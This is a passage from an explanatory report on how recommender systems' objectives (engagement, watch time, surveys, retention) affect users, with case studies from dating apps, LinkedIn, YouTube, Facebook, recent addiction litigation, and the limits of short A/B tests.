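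The limited evidence points both ways. In an interview with Fortune (2024), McLeod denied that Hinge's algorithm steers users towards paid accounts and said that the business depends on overall user growth. An app known for keeping people single would presumably struggle to attract new users. Match Group's chief executive told investors to expect Tinder's revenue to keep falling in 2026, partly because changes meant to improve users' results would reduce revenue in the short term (AllMind AI, *Match Group Q4 2025 Match Group Inc Earnings Call*).

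On the other hand, Hinge's most expensive subscription offers "enhanced recommendations" and shows the subscriber's profile to others sooner, so payment affects the order of profiles, as it does with sponsored products in a shop. Celdir and colleagues find that revenue and matches can rise together, but the suspicion is about relationships. A company could profit from users who match often, go on a few pleasant dates and keep returning to the app. Subscriptions are a poor check on this, because users who find a partner and users who are dissatisfied both have a reason to cancel.

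### Couples who met online

Rios and colleagues cite survey figures showing that, among American couples who met in 2017, 39% of heterosexual couples and 65% of same-sex couples met online. *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) puts the heterosexual share above 40% by 2021. Many of these people would have met someone else without the internet, so the figures are a better measure of the apps' importance than of their benefit.

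*What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Cacioppo and colleagues in which couples who had met online tended to be more satisfied with their marriages than couples who had met offline. But people who looked for a spouse online in those years may have differed from other people, for example in how much they wanted to marry. Dating sites were also different then, and often used long questionnaires instead of today's quick judgements of photos.

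Büyükeren and colleagues avoid some of these problems by studying Tinder's arrival at American colleges. The company first promoted the app through fraternities and sororities, so the researchers compared their members with other students before and after the launch, using surveys of about 1.1 million students. Tinder increased members' sexual partners by 0.22 a year on average, but it did not make them more likely to be living with a partner or change how many relationship problems they reported. Their mental health improved slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. Reports of sexual assault rose by 2 percentage points, from an average of 8.7%, and diagnoses of sexually transmitted diseases also increased. Sexual activity became more unequal, especially among men.

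The number of matches would have suggested success throughout. A count of matches or messages would not record the harms that appeared, such as assault, or the improvement in mental health.

Ershov and colleagues studied online dating at the county level in the United States. To separate its effects from other local changes, they used the part of each county's usage that was predictable from usage in counties 20 to 100 km away. The table shows the estimated effect of a 1% increase in online dating sessions.

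| | Dating websites, 2002–2013 | Mobile apps, 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Marriages | No significant change | −0.40% |
| Divorces | +0.50% | −0.33% |

The researchers suggest that websites made it easier to leave an unsatisfying marriage, while mobile apps made searching so easy, and gave people so little information about each other, that fewer matches led to relationships. Some groups differed from the average. Websites raised marriage rates among younger users without raising divorce rates, and apps for LGBTQ+ people also raised marriage rates.

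These estimates imply that, if the effect grew in proportion to usage, a county whose use of dating apps rose by a quarter would have about 10% fewer marriages. An effect this large calls for caution, because the method assumes that neighbouring counties' usage affects local marriages only through local dating, and a regional change in attitudes to marriage could break this assumption. The researchers draw no conclusion about welfare. People may be better or worse off after a divorce, and some may be better off for not having married.

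None of these studies isolates the algorithm's effect. They compare people who met online with people who didn't, or places and groups with more and less online dating, so their results may also reflect how an app changes the number of strangers a person can meet and how easily they can talk. In 2012, Eli Finkel and colleagues argued that there was no strong evidence that matching algorithms produced better romantic outcomes than ordinary offline dating. *Who is Dating Whom* (2014) summarises their view that part of the problem was that most of the algorithms looked for similarity, which matters less to a relationship than the sites assumed. The same paper describes research by Hitsch and colleagues, who found that a dating site's actual matches were close to the best available, judged by the preferences users revealed through their behaviour on the site. These findings are compatible, because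 a site may be good at finding the people its users want to contact even if those users can't predict well whom they'll be happy with.

This evidence is much thinner than that from randomised experiments on feeds. An equivalent experiment for dating would assign whole cities to different algorithms and ask users a year later whether they had a partner and how the relationship was going. The Houston test had the right design for assigning algorithms, but it lasted a week and counted matches.

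### Job leads from LinkedIn's suggestions

Job outcomes are easier to follow because people publish their employment histories on LinkedIn. The site's "People You May Know" feature suggests members to connect with and has the same two-sided structure as a dating app. Its algorithm combines three predictions, none of them about jobs: whether a member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept, and how much the two will engage with each other afterwards.

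LinkedIn's engineers regularly tested different versions of this algorithm, some of which suggested more close contacts and others more distant ones. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* says that the engineers ended up running social experiments. The tests, in 2015 and 2019, involved more than 20 million people, who had not signed up for a study of their careers. A team led by Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn and Guillaume Saint-Jacques later analysed the results for *Science* (2022).

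The researchers wanted to test a famous sociological theory, Mark Granovetter's "strength of weak ties", which holds that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work because they know about different jobs. One of their measures of a tie's strength was how many connections two people had in common:

strength = M/(D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

M is the number of shared connections, and D₁ and D₂ are the two people's total connections. If each has 100 connections, the strength is about 0.05 when they share 10 and 0.34 when they share 50. The other measure was how often the two exchanged messages.

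The researchers then counted how often a new connection led to a job at the other person's company. A move counted only if the other person already worked there, and the two were already connected, at least a year before the member joined. In ordinary records, stronger ties went with more of these moves, but the experiments reversed that result. More shared connections made a job move more likely up to about ten, and less likely beyond that. When tie strength was measured by messages, the contacts who exchanged the fewest helped most.

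*Weak ties, failed tries, and success* (2022), a commentary in the same issue, describes the study as a causal test of a cornerstone of social science. The study is also the clearest case in this field of a recommender producing a benefit that wasn't part of its objective. The tests changed only the suggested connections, not job recommendations or job search, so the effect must have come through the people members met.

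However, the benefit was not entirely an accident. LinkedIn is a professional network and one of the largest sites for job adverts, and many people join it to find work. Connections there are likely to be more useful for that purpose than connections on a site for sharing holiday photos. The engineers didn't have to include jobs in the formula because members already had work in mind when they decided whom to invite.

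The objective also did not reliably select the most useful connections. Suppose a member has a 0.4 chance of inviting a colleague with 50 shared connections, who has a 0.8 chance of accepting. The member also has a 0.2 chance of inviting an acquaintance with ten shared connections, who has a 0.6 chance of accepting. The chance of a new connection is 0.32 for the colleague and 0.12 for the acquaintance, so a ranking by new connections puts the colleague first, even if the acquaintance is more likely to lead to a job. The third prediction, engagement, could make this worse, since the contacts who exchanged the most messages were the least useful for finding work. LinkedIn's actual weights might favour either person, but none of the three predictions accounts for how likely a connection is to lead to a job.

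The study also doesn't show whether people's new jobs were better paid or more enjoyable, or whether those jobs would otherwise have gone to other applicants. Because the experiments compared kinds of connection, they can't show how many jobs the feature has produced overall. Weak ties led to more job applications than strong ties in industries that rely heavily on software, but strong ties led to more in industries that rely on it less.

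To include jobs in its objective, LinkedIn would have to wait more than a year to see whether a connection had led to one. The researchers had the same problem with the 2019 tests, which were too recent to show long-term job moves, so they compared industries using job applications in the following three months.

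## What happened when companies changed the metric

Some companies have replaced one objective with another and later described the results, but outsiders can rarely check these accounts. A company tends to publish the results it likes, while leakers and opposing lawyers pick documents that make it look bad. It makes sense to treat all of these accounts as case reports. The most detailed ones are about YouTube and Facebook.

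### YouTube: clicks, minutes and stars

Before 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to increase views, so a misleading title could get a video recommended more even if viewers soon stopped watching. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who had worked on the recommender for over a decade, describes a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon match highlights. The fan clicks on several videos of people talking about the match in their bedrooms before finding any footage. All of these videos succeed if success is measured by clicks. Measuring watch time instead favors the highlights, because the fan watches them for twenty minutes and each of the other videos for only a few seconds.

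In March 2012 YouTube began to favour suggestions that increased how long people watched, and it later announced the same change for search results. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow. Reports conflict on whether total viewing time rose or fell. In a 2012 statement, YouTube reported an immediate increase across the site but gave no figures. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had fallen along with views, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If views fell by 20% and each lasted 17% longer, total viewing fell by about 7%. The two accounts could both be right if YouTube was comparing users with and without the new ranking and Softpedia was comparing one month with another.

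Later figures were more favorable to the change. Cunningham and colleagues note that YouTube reported a long-run rise in retention, and Business Insider cites the company as saying that watch time grew by 50% per year after 2012. But smartphones and faster connections were also spreading in those years, so the new objective probably explains only part of that growth.

Creators adapted within months. Some shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might backfire, because it was counting a video's contribution to the whole viewing session. The creators' response was an early real-world example of the game that Immorlica and colleagues describe.

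A watch-time objective also favours videos that people find hard to turn off. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. According to Fortune (2019), critics inside and outside the company argued that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

YouTube surveys some viewers about a video they have watched and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five stars. Someone who watches a ten-minute video and gives it five stars, then a thirty-minute video and gives it two, has 40 minutes of watch time and 10 minutes of valued watchtime. Most people never see a survey about most videos, so YouTube uses a model to predict the ratings they would give. It checks the predictions against some survey responses that it keeps out of the model's training data.

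The company has kept the old measures and added these to them. YouTube's *Recommendations*, its current description of the system, lists satisfaction surveys and a channel's reputation alongside viewing behaviour, and a 2025 interview in Search Engine Journal describes clicks and watch time as still important. The direction of the change seems sensible, but Goodrow's account gives no figure for how much the surveys improved viewers' satisfaction, and the size of the effect is unknown outside the company.

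### Facebook: more comments, much the same well-being

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would shift its focus from showing people relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions", especially with friends and family. The new ranking favoured posts predicted to start conversations. But people also comment when they are angry, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing leaked documents, that Facebook staff had warned that the change was rewarding outrage.

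Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix (*Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, 2024) that many publishers said they were putting out content they weren't proud of because Meta rewarded it. Iyer now campaigns for different feed designs, so he isn't neutral, but publishers had little reason to invent a complaint that made them look bad.

The company measured the effect on users by comparing them with a holdout. Cunningham and colleagues collected the results from leaked documents.

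| What Facebook asked about | Effect of the 2018 ranking |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction, highest level | 0.5% more people |
| Satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who mattered to the user | Not significant, or barely |
| General well-being, in a survey of 100,000 people after six months | No difference |

The rise in satisfaction was real but tiny. If 2,000 of every 10,000 people would otherwise have chosen the top rating, a 0.5% increase brings the number to 2,010.

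The well-being result is more informative than most null results because the sample was so large. If Facebook divided the 100,000 people evenly, it could have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. In Allcott and colleagues' 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The new objective's effect on the average user's well-being was therefore probably much smaller than the effect of having an account, though this conclusion would be weaker if the holdout was much smaller than half the sample. Like other experiments on individual users, the comparison also misses any harm that came through publishers and politicians.

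In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. In the earlier example, where a like was worth 1 and a reply 10, the complaint about cyclists scored 0.34 and the photograph of the dog scored 0.20. If Facebook had classed the complaint as political, only its likes would have counted, and it would have scored 0.04. Two other platforms at the 2024 workshop, which the participants couldn't name, also changed how they ranked political and health content.

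Meta has since moved back towards its earlier approach. In January 2025 it announced that it would treat political posts from accounts people follow more like any other post, using signals such as likes and views. It did not specify in the announcement how much weight it would give predicted comments.

### Are the worst posts the most engaging?

Thick tails are a reason to check the most successful posts separately, as Facebook did in 2020. Among the top 1–2% of posts by reach, users were more likely than average to call a post bad for the world and less likely to call it good. Zuckerberg had written in 2018 that people engage more with posts the closer they come to breaking the rules, even when people say afterwards that they didn't like them.

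Goodrow disagrees about YouTube. He says the company has seen no evidence that "borderline" videos, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, are more engaging on average, and that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views than others. But YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, two years before he wrote this, which must have reduced their views. An average also can't show whether a few borderline videos are extremely engaging.

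Facebook's findings have a similar weakness. Suppose a feed shows only posts that are either very engaging or very good. Any dull post in it must be good and any bad post must be engaging, so engagement and quality will be negatively correlated among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated among all posts. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this, though the workshop's participants still believed that the conflict was real and often large, especially for posts about politics and health. Most of them work or worked on ranking and have seen data that outsiders haven't, so their agreement is some evidence that the conflict is real.

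### Four ways to correct an engagement score

Companies mostly keep predicted engagement in the ranking score and add other signals to it, the oldest being a measure of quality. YouTube pays people to judge a sample of videos using written guidelines, which cover such things as whether a video delivers what it promises and the speaker's reputation. A classifier trained on their judgements scores every other video, and the company then adds a bonus or penalty to the ranking score. Facebook has also used signals that don't need raters, such as how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere, because a site that gets almost all its visitors from Facebook is more likely to rely on clickbait.

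YouTube says that its 2019 demotion of "borderline" videos led Americans to spend 70% less time watching recommended ones from channels they didn't subscribe to. This shows that the demotion worked as intended, but not that viewers were better off. YouTube's earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos is better evidence of a benefit to viewers. Total watch time dipped in the first weeks but had risen by 0.5% after two and a half months, evidently because people found other things to watch.

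A company can also rank by item-level surveys, although it can only ever survey a tiny fraction of the posts that people see. It handles this in roughly the same way as clicks:

1. It shows a question, such as whether a post was worth the user's time, to a random sample of users about a random sample of posts.
2. It trains a model to predict the answers from what it knows about the user, the post and the user's past behaviour.
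3. For every candidate post, the model estimates how this user would answer.
4. The company multiplies the estimate by a weight and adds it to the ranking score.

Random sampling gives surveys an advantage over clicks and comments, most of which come from a small group of very active users. Predictions of survey answers are rough. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, but the earlier bell curve example shows that even a correlation this weak can be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

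A company has a lot of influence over a survey's results because it chooses the question. According to former employees, Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A company can therefore use a survey to justify a decision it has already made. Surveys also can't replace quality signals. In Goodrow's own example, some viewers are very satisfied with flat-earth videos, so a system that relied on their ratings would recommend more of them.

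Negative feedback is easier to collect. Facebook and Instagram put a small X button on each post, which users can click to remove the post and signal that they didn't want it. Only a few per cent of users use most feed controls, but more use the X button because it is in plain view. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict these dislikes and gave them weight in the ranking. The share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Published code from 2026 for the social network X similarly subtracts points for predicted blocks, mutes and reports.

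Groups of users can exploit negative feedback by organising to dislike their opponents' posts. Platforms respond by limiting how much any one user's dislikes count, or by giving less weight to dislikes from users who seem to abuse them.

Some systems favour posts that diverse users approve of, because such approval is harder to fake. They use people's past behaviour to estimate where they stand on whatever divides them most, often politics, and favour posts that both sides like. Suppose one post has 90 likes from the left and 10 from the right, and another has 40 from each. The first has more likes in total, 100 to 80, but the second ranks higher, 40 to 10, if the system counts only likes from whichever side gave fewer. Real systems apply the same idea with more elaborate statistics. Twitter used it to choose the notes that users attach to misleading tweets, and found that notes with diverse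 support were more helpful and more accurate. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with politically mixed support were more respectful.

Agreement between two sides can still leave out a third group that both dislike, and people may not want to see a post just because nobody objects to it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the algorithm that favoured broad approval reduced time on X by 17%, so this correction may be costly for a company whose users come for arguments.

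Sources differ on how widely companies use these corrections. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were predicting survey answers, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* calls surveys "far from pervasive" as signals for recommendation. The platforms at the workshop were probably not typical, since they had sent staff to spend a day discussing alternatives to engagement. The institute also found that companies often judge employees by engagement. An engineer whose bonus depends on watch time has little reason to propose a survey term that might reduce it.

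Some companies use surveys only to evaluate changes, which takes far fewer answers than ranking every post. Pinterest, for example, asks users about qualities such as inspiration and relevance before it launches a new model.

### Asking people whether they will come back

*Retentive Relevance* (2026), by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, is Meta's most detailed recent account of survey-based ranking. After showing a video, an unnamed large platform asked some users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They asked separate groups of users whether a video had been worth their time and whether it matched their interests.

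The researchers then tried to predict whether each user would come back the next day. The basic model used the user's activity over the past 28 days and on the same day, and the researchers added one survey answer at a time.

| Information in the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
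| Plus worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

The result in the second row is impressive for a single question about a single video. The third row is more troubling, because whether people thought a video was worth their time added nothing to a forecast of whether they would return. Retention would be better evidence of user welfare if people came back more often after videos they considered worthwhile. One video may be too small a part of anyone's day for us to detect such an effect, and people who said that a type of video was worth their time also tended to say they would return for it (correlation 0.63). But the result gives some support to the critics who compare return visits to cigarettes.

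To use the question in ranking, the researchers trained a model to predict the probability, p, that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely". They left out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. The system changes a video's existing score only when the prediction is fairly confident:

- if p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus, α
- if p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p)
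- otherwise, it leaves the score alone.

With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, a video with p = 0.80 gains 0.05, one with p = 0.60 gains nothing, and one with p = 0.18 loses 0.10. The penalty grows as p falls, but the bonus is fixed.

A 14-day A/B test produced these changes.

| Measure | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Likes | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
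| Skipped videos | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Content that users reported | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

All the measures moved in the direction the company wanted, but the effect on retention was tiny, about one extra session in 3,300. The falls in reports and "not interested" responses were larger and are better established, and they suggest that the penalty removed some videos people disliked.

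The effect was small, possibly because the ranking has to use predicted answers instead of people's actual ones. The actual answers improved the forecast because they contain information that behaviour doesn't. The model predicts answers largely from behaviour, so the predictions may lose much of that information.

Bakhshi and colleagues suggest that ranking by intentions can resolve the conflict between growth and responsibility, though they acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish long-run value. Their question also doesn't capture whether people want to return. Someone who expects to be back tomorrow for more celebrity gossip, but wishes otherwise, should answer "very likely". The measure is therefore a better proxy for retention than for user welfare, and it would miss any harm that retention misses. Meta also introduced survey-based ranking for Reels, its short videos, in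 2026, so the practice is spreading within the company.

### What the Los Angeles trial revealed

A series of American lawsuits over addictive design has made it possible to compare companies' public accounts of their goals with what their executives wrote to one another. In the first to reach a jury in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. argued that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and Google liable on 25 March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), and awarded $6 million, according to Fortune (2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that both companies were appealing. A second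 Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection when Snap settled with two plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

The exhibits include several goals for time spent. The third in the table comes from a separate case in Oakland, described in The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*.

| Year | Source | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | YouTube | A billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016 |
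| 2015 | Email from Zuckerberg | 12% more time spent in 2016 |
| 2016 | Internal email about Instagram | "Teen time spent" as the overall company goal |
| 2022 | Performance review by Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram | Cultural relevance, measured by time and sharing, particularly with teenagers |

*YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) gives the dates of YouTube's goal. *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (Axios, 2026) describes the 2015 email. Another document set a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, although the minimum age was 13. Zuckerberg told the court he didn't remember the context, according to *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (WBHM).

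These are company goals, so they don't reveal the weights in any ranking score. In 2015 the chief executive himself was setting a target for time spent, which complicates Cunningham's picture of companies whose leaders care most about retention while their teams pursue short-run engagement.

Zuckerberg testified that Meta had dropped such targets for its teams long ago. *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that most of the documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018. Those dates fit his account, but Mosseri's review is harder to reconcile with it. Zuckerberg said that time was one of the few measures by which Meta could compare itself with competitors. He also argued that people do more of what they find valuable, and that overuse would hurt the company in the long run. According to Dawn, Goodrow defended YouTube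 similarly, saying it "is not designed to maximize time".

Both defences assume that extra time mostly comes from extra value. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it can also come from moreishness, and a time target rewards both equally. Some employees seem to have suspected this. Fortune (2026) reported that one Meta employee had told colleagues in a message that Instagram was "like a drug". Such remarks show only what one person thought at the time, and K.G.M.'s lawyers chose them from thousands of pages.

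In *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman said nobody disputed that Meta had sought engagement. The dispute was over whether it had addicted and harmed users in ways the law recognises. The verdict concerned one person and the whole product, including its notifications, endless scrolling and ranking, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the objective or how many other users suffered similar harm.

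Estimates of that number vary widely with the measure. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) describes a survey of American adults on Instagram in which about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, but 18% agreed at least somewhat that they felt addicted. The article concludes that people overestimate their addiction. The gap could also mean that many people use Instagram more than they would like without being ill, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict.

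### A legal limit on time

In the Oakland case, a large group of states accused Meta of ensnaring young people and misleading the public about the risks. Meta settled in August 2026 without admitting liability. Under the terms reported by PPC Land (2026), Meta will pay up to about $17.2 billion and set a default limit for teenagers of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, which only a parent can relax. By late December 2026, Meta must also let teenagers choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow as their default, and ask them periodically whether they want it.

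Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default. Its own research, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that this will change how many teenagers see like counts more than it changes how they feel. Only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. In an Instagram study, hiding likes reduced reports of negative comparison with other people by 2% and had no measurable effect on well-being.

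A limit on minutes is underspecified, just as a goal of maximizing them is, because neither accounts for what the minutes were worth. The settlement partly allows for this by not counting time spent on messages or on videos at least 22 minutes long. That exception would give Meta a reason to stretch short videos, as Goodhart's law predicts, so the agreement still counts compilations and videos padded with silence or a still image. But a teenager's two hours count the same whether they are spent on a friend's news or a stranger's arguments.

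The settlement also requires pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested using such interruptions to test whether people want to be on the app. Meta must give an independent auditor data on how the pauses perform among heavy users. If the auditor publishes how many teenagers leave the app at the pauses, outsiders will have a measure of moreishness that doesn't depend on the company's own account.

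## What A/B tests catch and what they miss

Companies judge most changes to a recommender with A/B tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. The paper presents the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. How much damage gaps in an objective do depends partly on which kinds of harm these tests can detect before launch.

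### From test to launch

Suppose engineers want a feed to include more videos from accounts the user doesn't follow. They choose a *success metric*, the measure that the change should improve, and some guardrail metrics. They then show the new feed to a random 1% of users and compare them with another 1% after a set time. Most tests last two weeks or less, but they range from about three days to three months. A holiday-booking site has to run longer tests than a social network because people book holidays less often than they use social media.

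The results might look like these invented ones.

| Measure | Role | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Success metric | +0.8% | ±0.3 |
| App crashes | Guardrail | 0.0% | ±0.2 |
| Users who say they were bullied | Guardrail | +1% | ±4 |

Under a simple rule, the company launches the change if the success metric has significantly improved and no guardrail has significantly worsened. This change passes, but the margin of error on bullying is so wide that the true increase could be as high as 5%. The less precisely a company measures a harm, the more easily a harmful change gets through. A stricter rule would allow a launch only if the company could rule out an increase of more than, say, 2%, and this change would then need a larger test.

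With 95% margins of error, about 250 of every 10,000 changes that do nothing will look like improvements by chance. But test results are only one of several things that inform a company's decision to launch a change, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

After the launch, a company may keep a holdout, a group of users who don't get the change. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes one on Facebook's testing platform that gets none of the tested changes. Comparing this group with other users can reveal the combined effect of many launches whose individual effects are too small to measure. But engineers have to keep the old version running for the holdout, and the people in it miss any improvements.

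### A bug that looked like a success

A/B tests are good at stopping changes that staff wrongly believe will help. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. But a test can only be as good as its success metric, as the same researchers learned from an accident at Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

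In one Bing experiment, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts had become more useful relative to the results. Bing's leaders had chosen its share of all searches and its revenue per search as two of their main long-term goals, and the bug appeared to be a great success on both measures.

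Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

If each group in a test has 1,000 users who visit ten times a month and make two queries per visit, each group makes 20,000 queries a month. A bug that raises queries per visit to 2.2 in one group raises that group's total to 22,000. If frustrated users later cut their visits from ten to eight, the total falls to 17,600, but a short test may end before that happens.

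A larger share of searches is a reasonable goal for the company, since it usually means that more people have chosen Bing. But a test fixes the number of users in each group, so a change can only increase queries by getting more from those users, and making the results worse is one way to do that. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the main metric to increase, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. A later experiment supports this recommendation. When Bing deliberately made results less relevant, users first put more effort into rewording their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

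Nobody would have launched the bug, whatever the metrics said, but a team could launch a subtler change that does the same thing on a smaller scale if no engineer recognises it as a mistake. Sessions are also a better guide for a search engine than for a feed. If a search engine can't find a train timetable, people can easily get it elsewhere and have little reason to return, whereas a feed can bring people back by being moreish.

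### Effects that take months

Google found a similar conflict between early and late results when it studied adverts. Showing more adverts brings in more money immediately. But Greg Linden explains in the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) that a company showing more adverts has to use worse ones, and people gradually learn to look at and click on adverts less. The Google paper he discusses, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), calls this "ads blindness" and attributes it to the quality of the adverts people have already seen or clicked.

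In Google's tests, this learning followed a curve that rose steeply and then levelled off. Suppose that extra adverts raise revenue by 10% immediately, but that users eventually click 15% less, with half of that fall coming in the first four weeks. After t weeks,

revenue compared with before = 1.10 × [1 − 0.15 × (1 − ½^(t/4))]

| Weeks since the change | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
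| Change in revenue | +10% | +5.2% | +1.8% | −2.4% | −6.3% |

Google used long tests to build a model that predicts the later effects of adverts from the early ones, and it halved the number of adverts in its mobile search. A company that decided after two weeks would keep the adverts and lose money. Here the users' interest and the company's were the same, but only over a longer period than most tests cover.

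Facebook had a similar experience with notifications. In *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the company's data scientists describe a test in which some users received only a few notifications. These users were more satisfied but used Facebook less. The team suspected that the drop in use would not last and kept the test running for a year. Use slowly recovered, and by the end it was higher than in the control group.

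Instagram's older model favoured notifications that people were likely to click, but someone who opens the app every evening may click on a notification without needing it. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram switched to a model that estimates how much difference each notification makes, sent substantially fewer of them, and saw no decline in engagement. Fewer interruptions are probably good for most people. But the remaining notifications go to the people they are most likely to draw in, and some of those people may have been happily doing something else.

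Quality signals have produced the clearest reversals. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer quality signals, and removing the signals against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to display adverts) had the biggest effects. The other case is YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, mentioned earlier.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality signals | After a month, more activity on most measures, with impressions (posts shown) up about 0.4% | After two years, less activity |
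| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, 0.5% less watch time | After three months, more watch time than in the holdout |

A company that used activity as its success metric and decided after three or four weeks would have wrongly dropped Facebook's clickbait filter and wrongly rejected YouTube's demotion.

### How often results reverse

The workshop's participants nevertheless considered reversals rare. Experimenters at Microsoft could not find a case in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants also thought that published accounts exaggerate the problem, because a reversal makes a more interesting story than a stable result.

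They did name three exceptions: changes to quality or relevance signals, aggressive charging in games, and some price tests. Companies use quality signals to correct engagement scores, so short tests are least reliable for some of the changes most likely to help users. A company that trusts short tests too much will tend to reject corrections to its objective, even when they would eventually bring in more users.

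An effect can also grow or shrink a lot without changing direction. When Pinterest added a badge to alert users, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. More often, effects on retention grow. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to have half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the growth follows the same kind of curve as Google's, only about 28% of the effect has appeared after two weeks, so a change that will eventually drive away 1% of daily users has driven away less than 0.3% by then. Benefits can grow slowly too. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, the number of people watching at least one video a day rose, and the gain was still growing after four months.

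As Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence that reversals are rare is limited because companies run few long tests and mostly reserve them for important changes. Companies also tend to stop a test early if the results are very bad or very good, so nobody finds out what would have happened later. On Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of a change in advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Facebook's reversal appeared in a two-year comparison, and very few changes are tested for that long.

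### Predicting later results from early ones

Companies can't wait two years before every decision, so many use a *surrogate metric*, a short-run measure that predicts a long-run outcome. The simplest is the early value of the outcome itself. For example, a company might use visits in the first two weeks to predict visits over two months.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked this method at Netflix. For each user, a model predicts the average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14:

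predicted average = β₀ + β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + … + β₁₄y₁₄

Here y₁ is the user's outcome on the first day, y₂ on the second, and so on. The model learns the weights, the βs, from users whose full 63 days are already known. Netflix then compares the average predictions for the treatment and control groups. As a simplified example, suppose the model predicts 0.2 hours plus 0.8 times a user's average over the first two weeks. If the control group averages 1 hour a day and the treatment group 1.05, the predictions are 1 and 1.04, so the predicted long-run gain is 0.04 hours.

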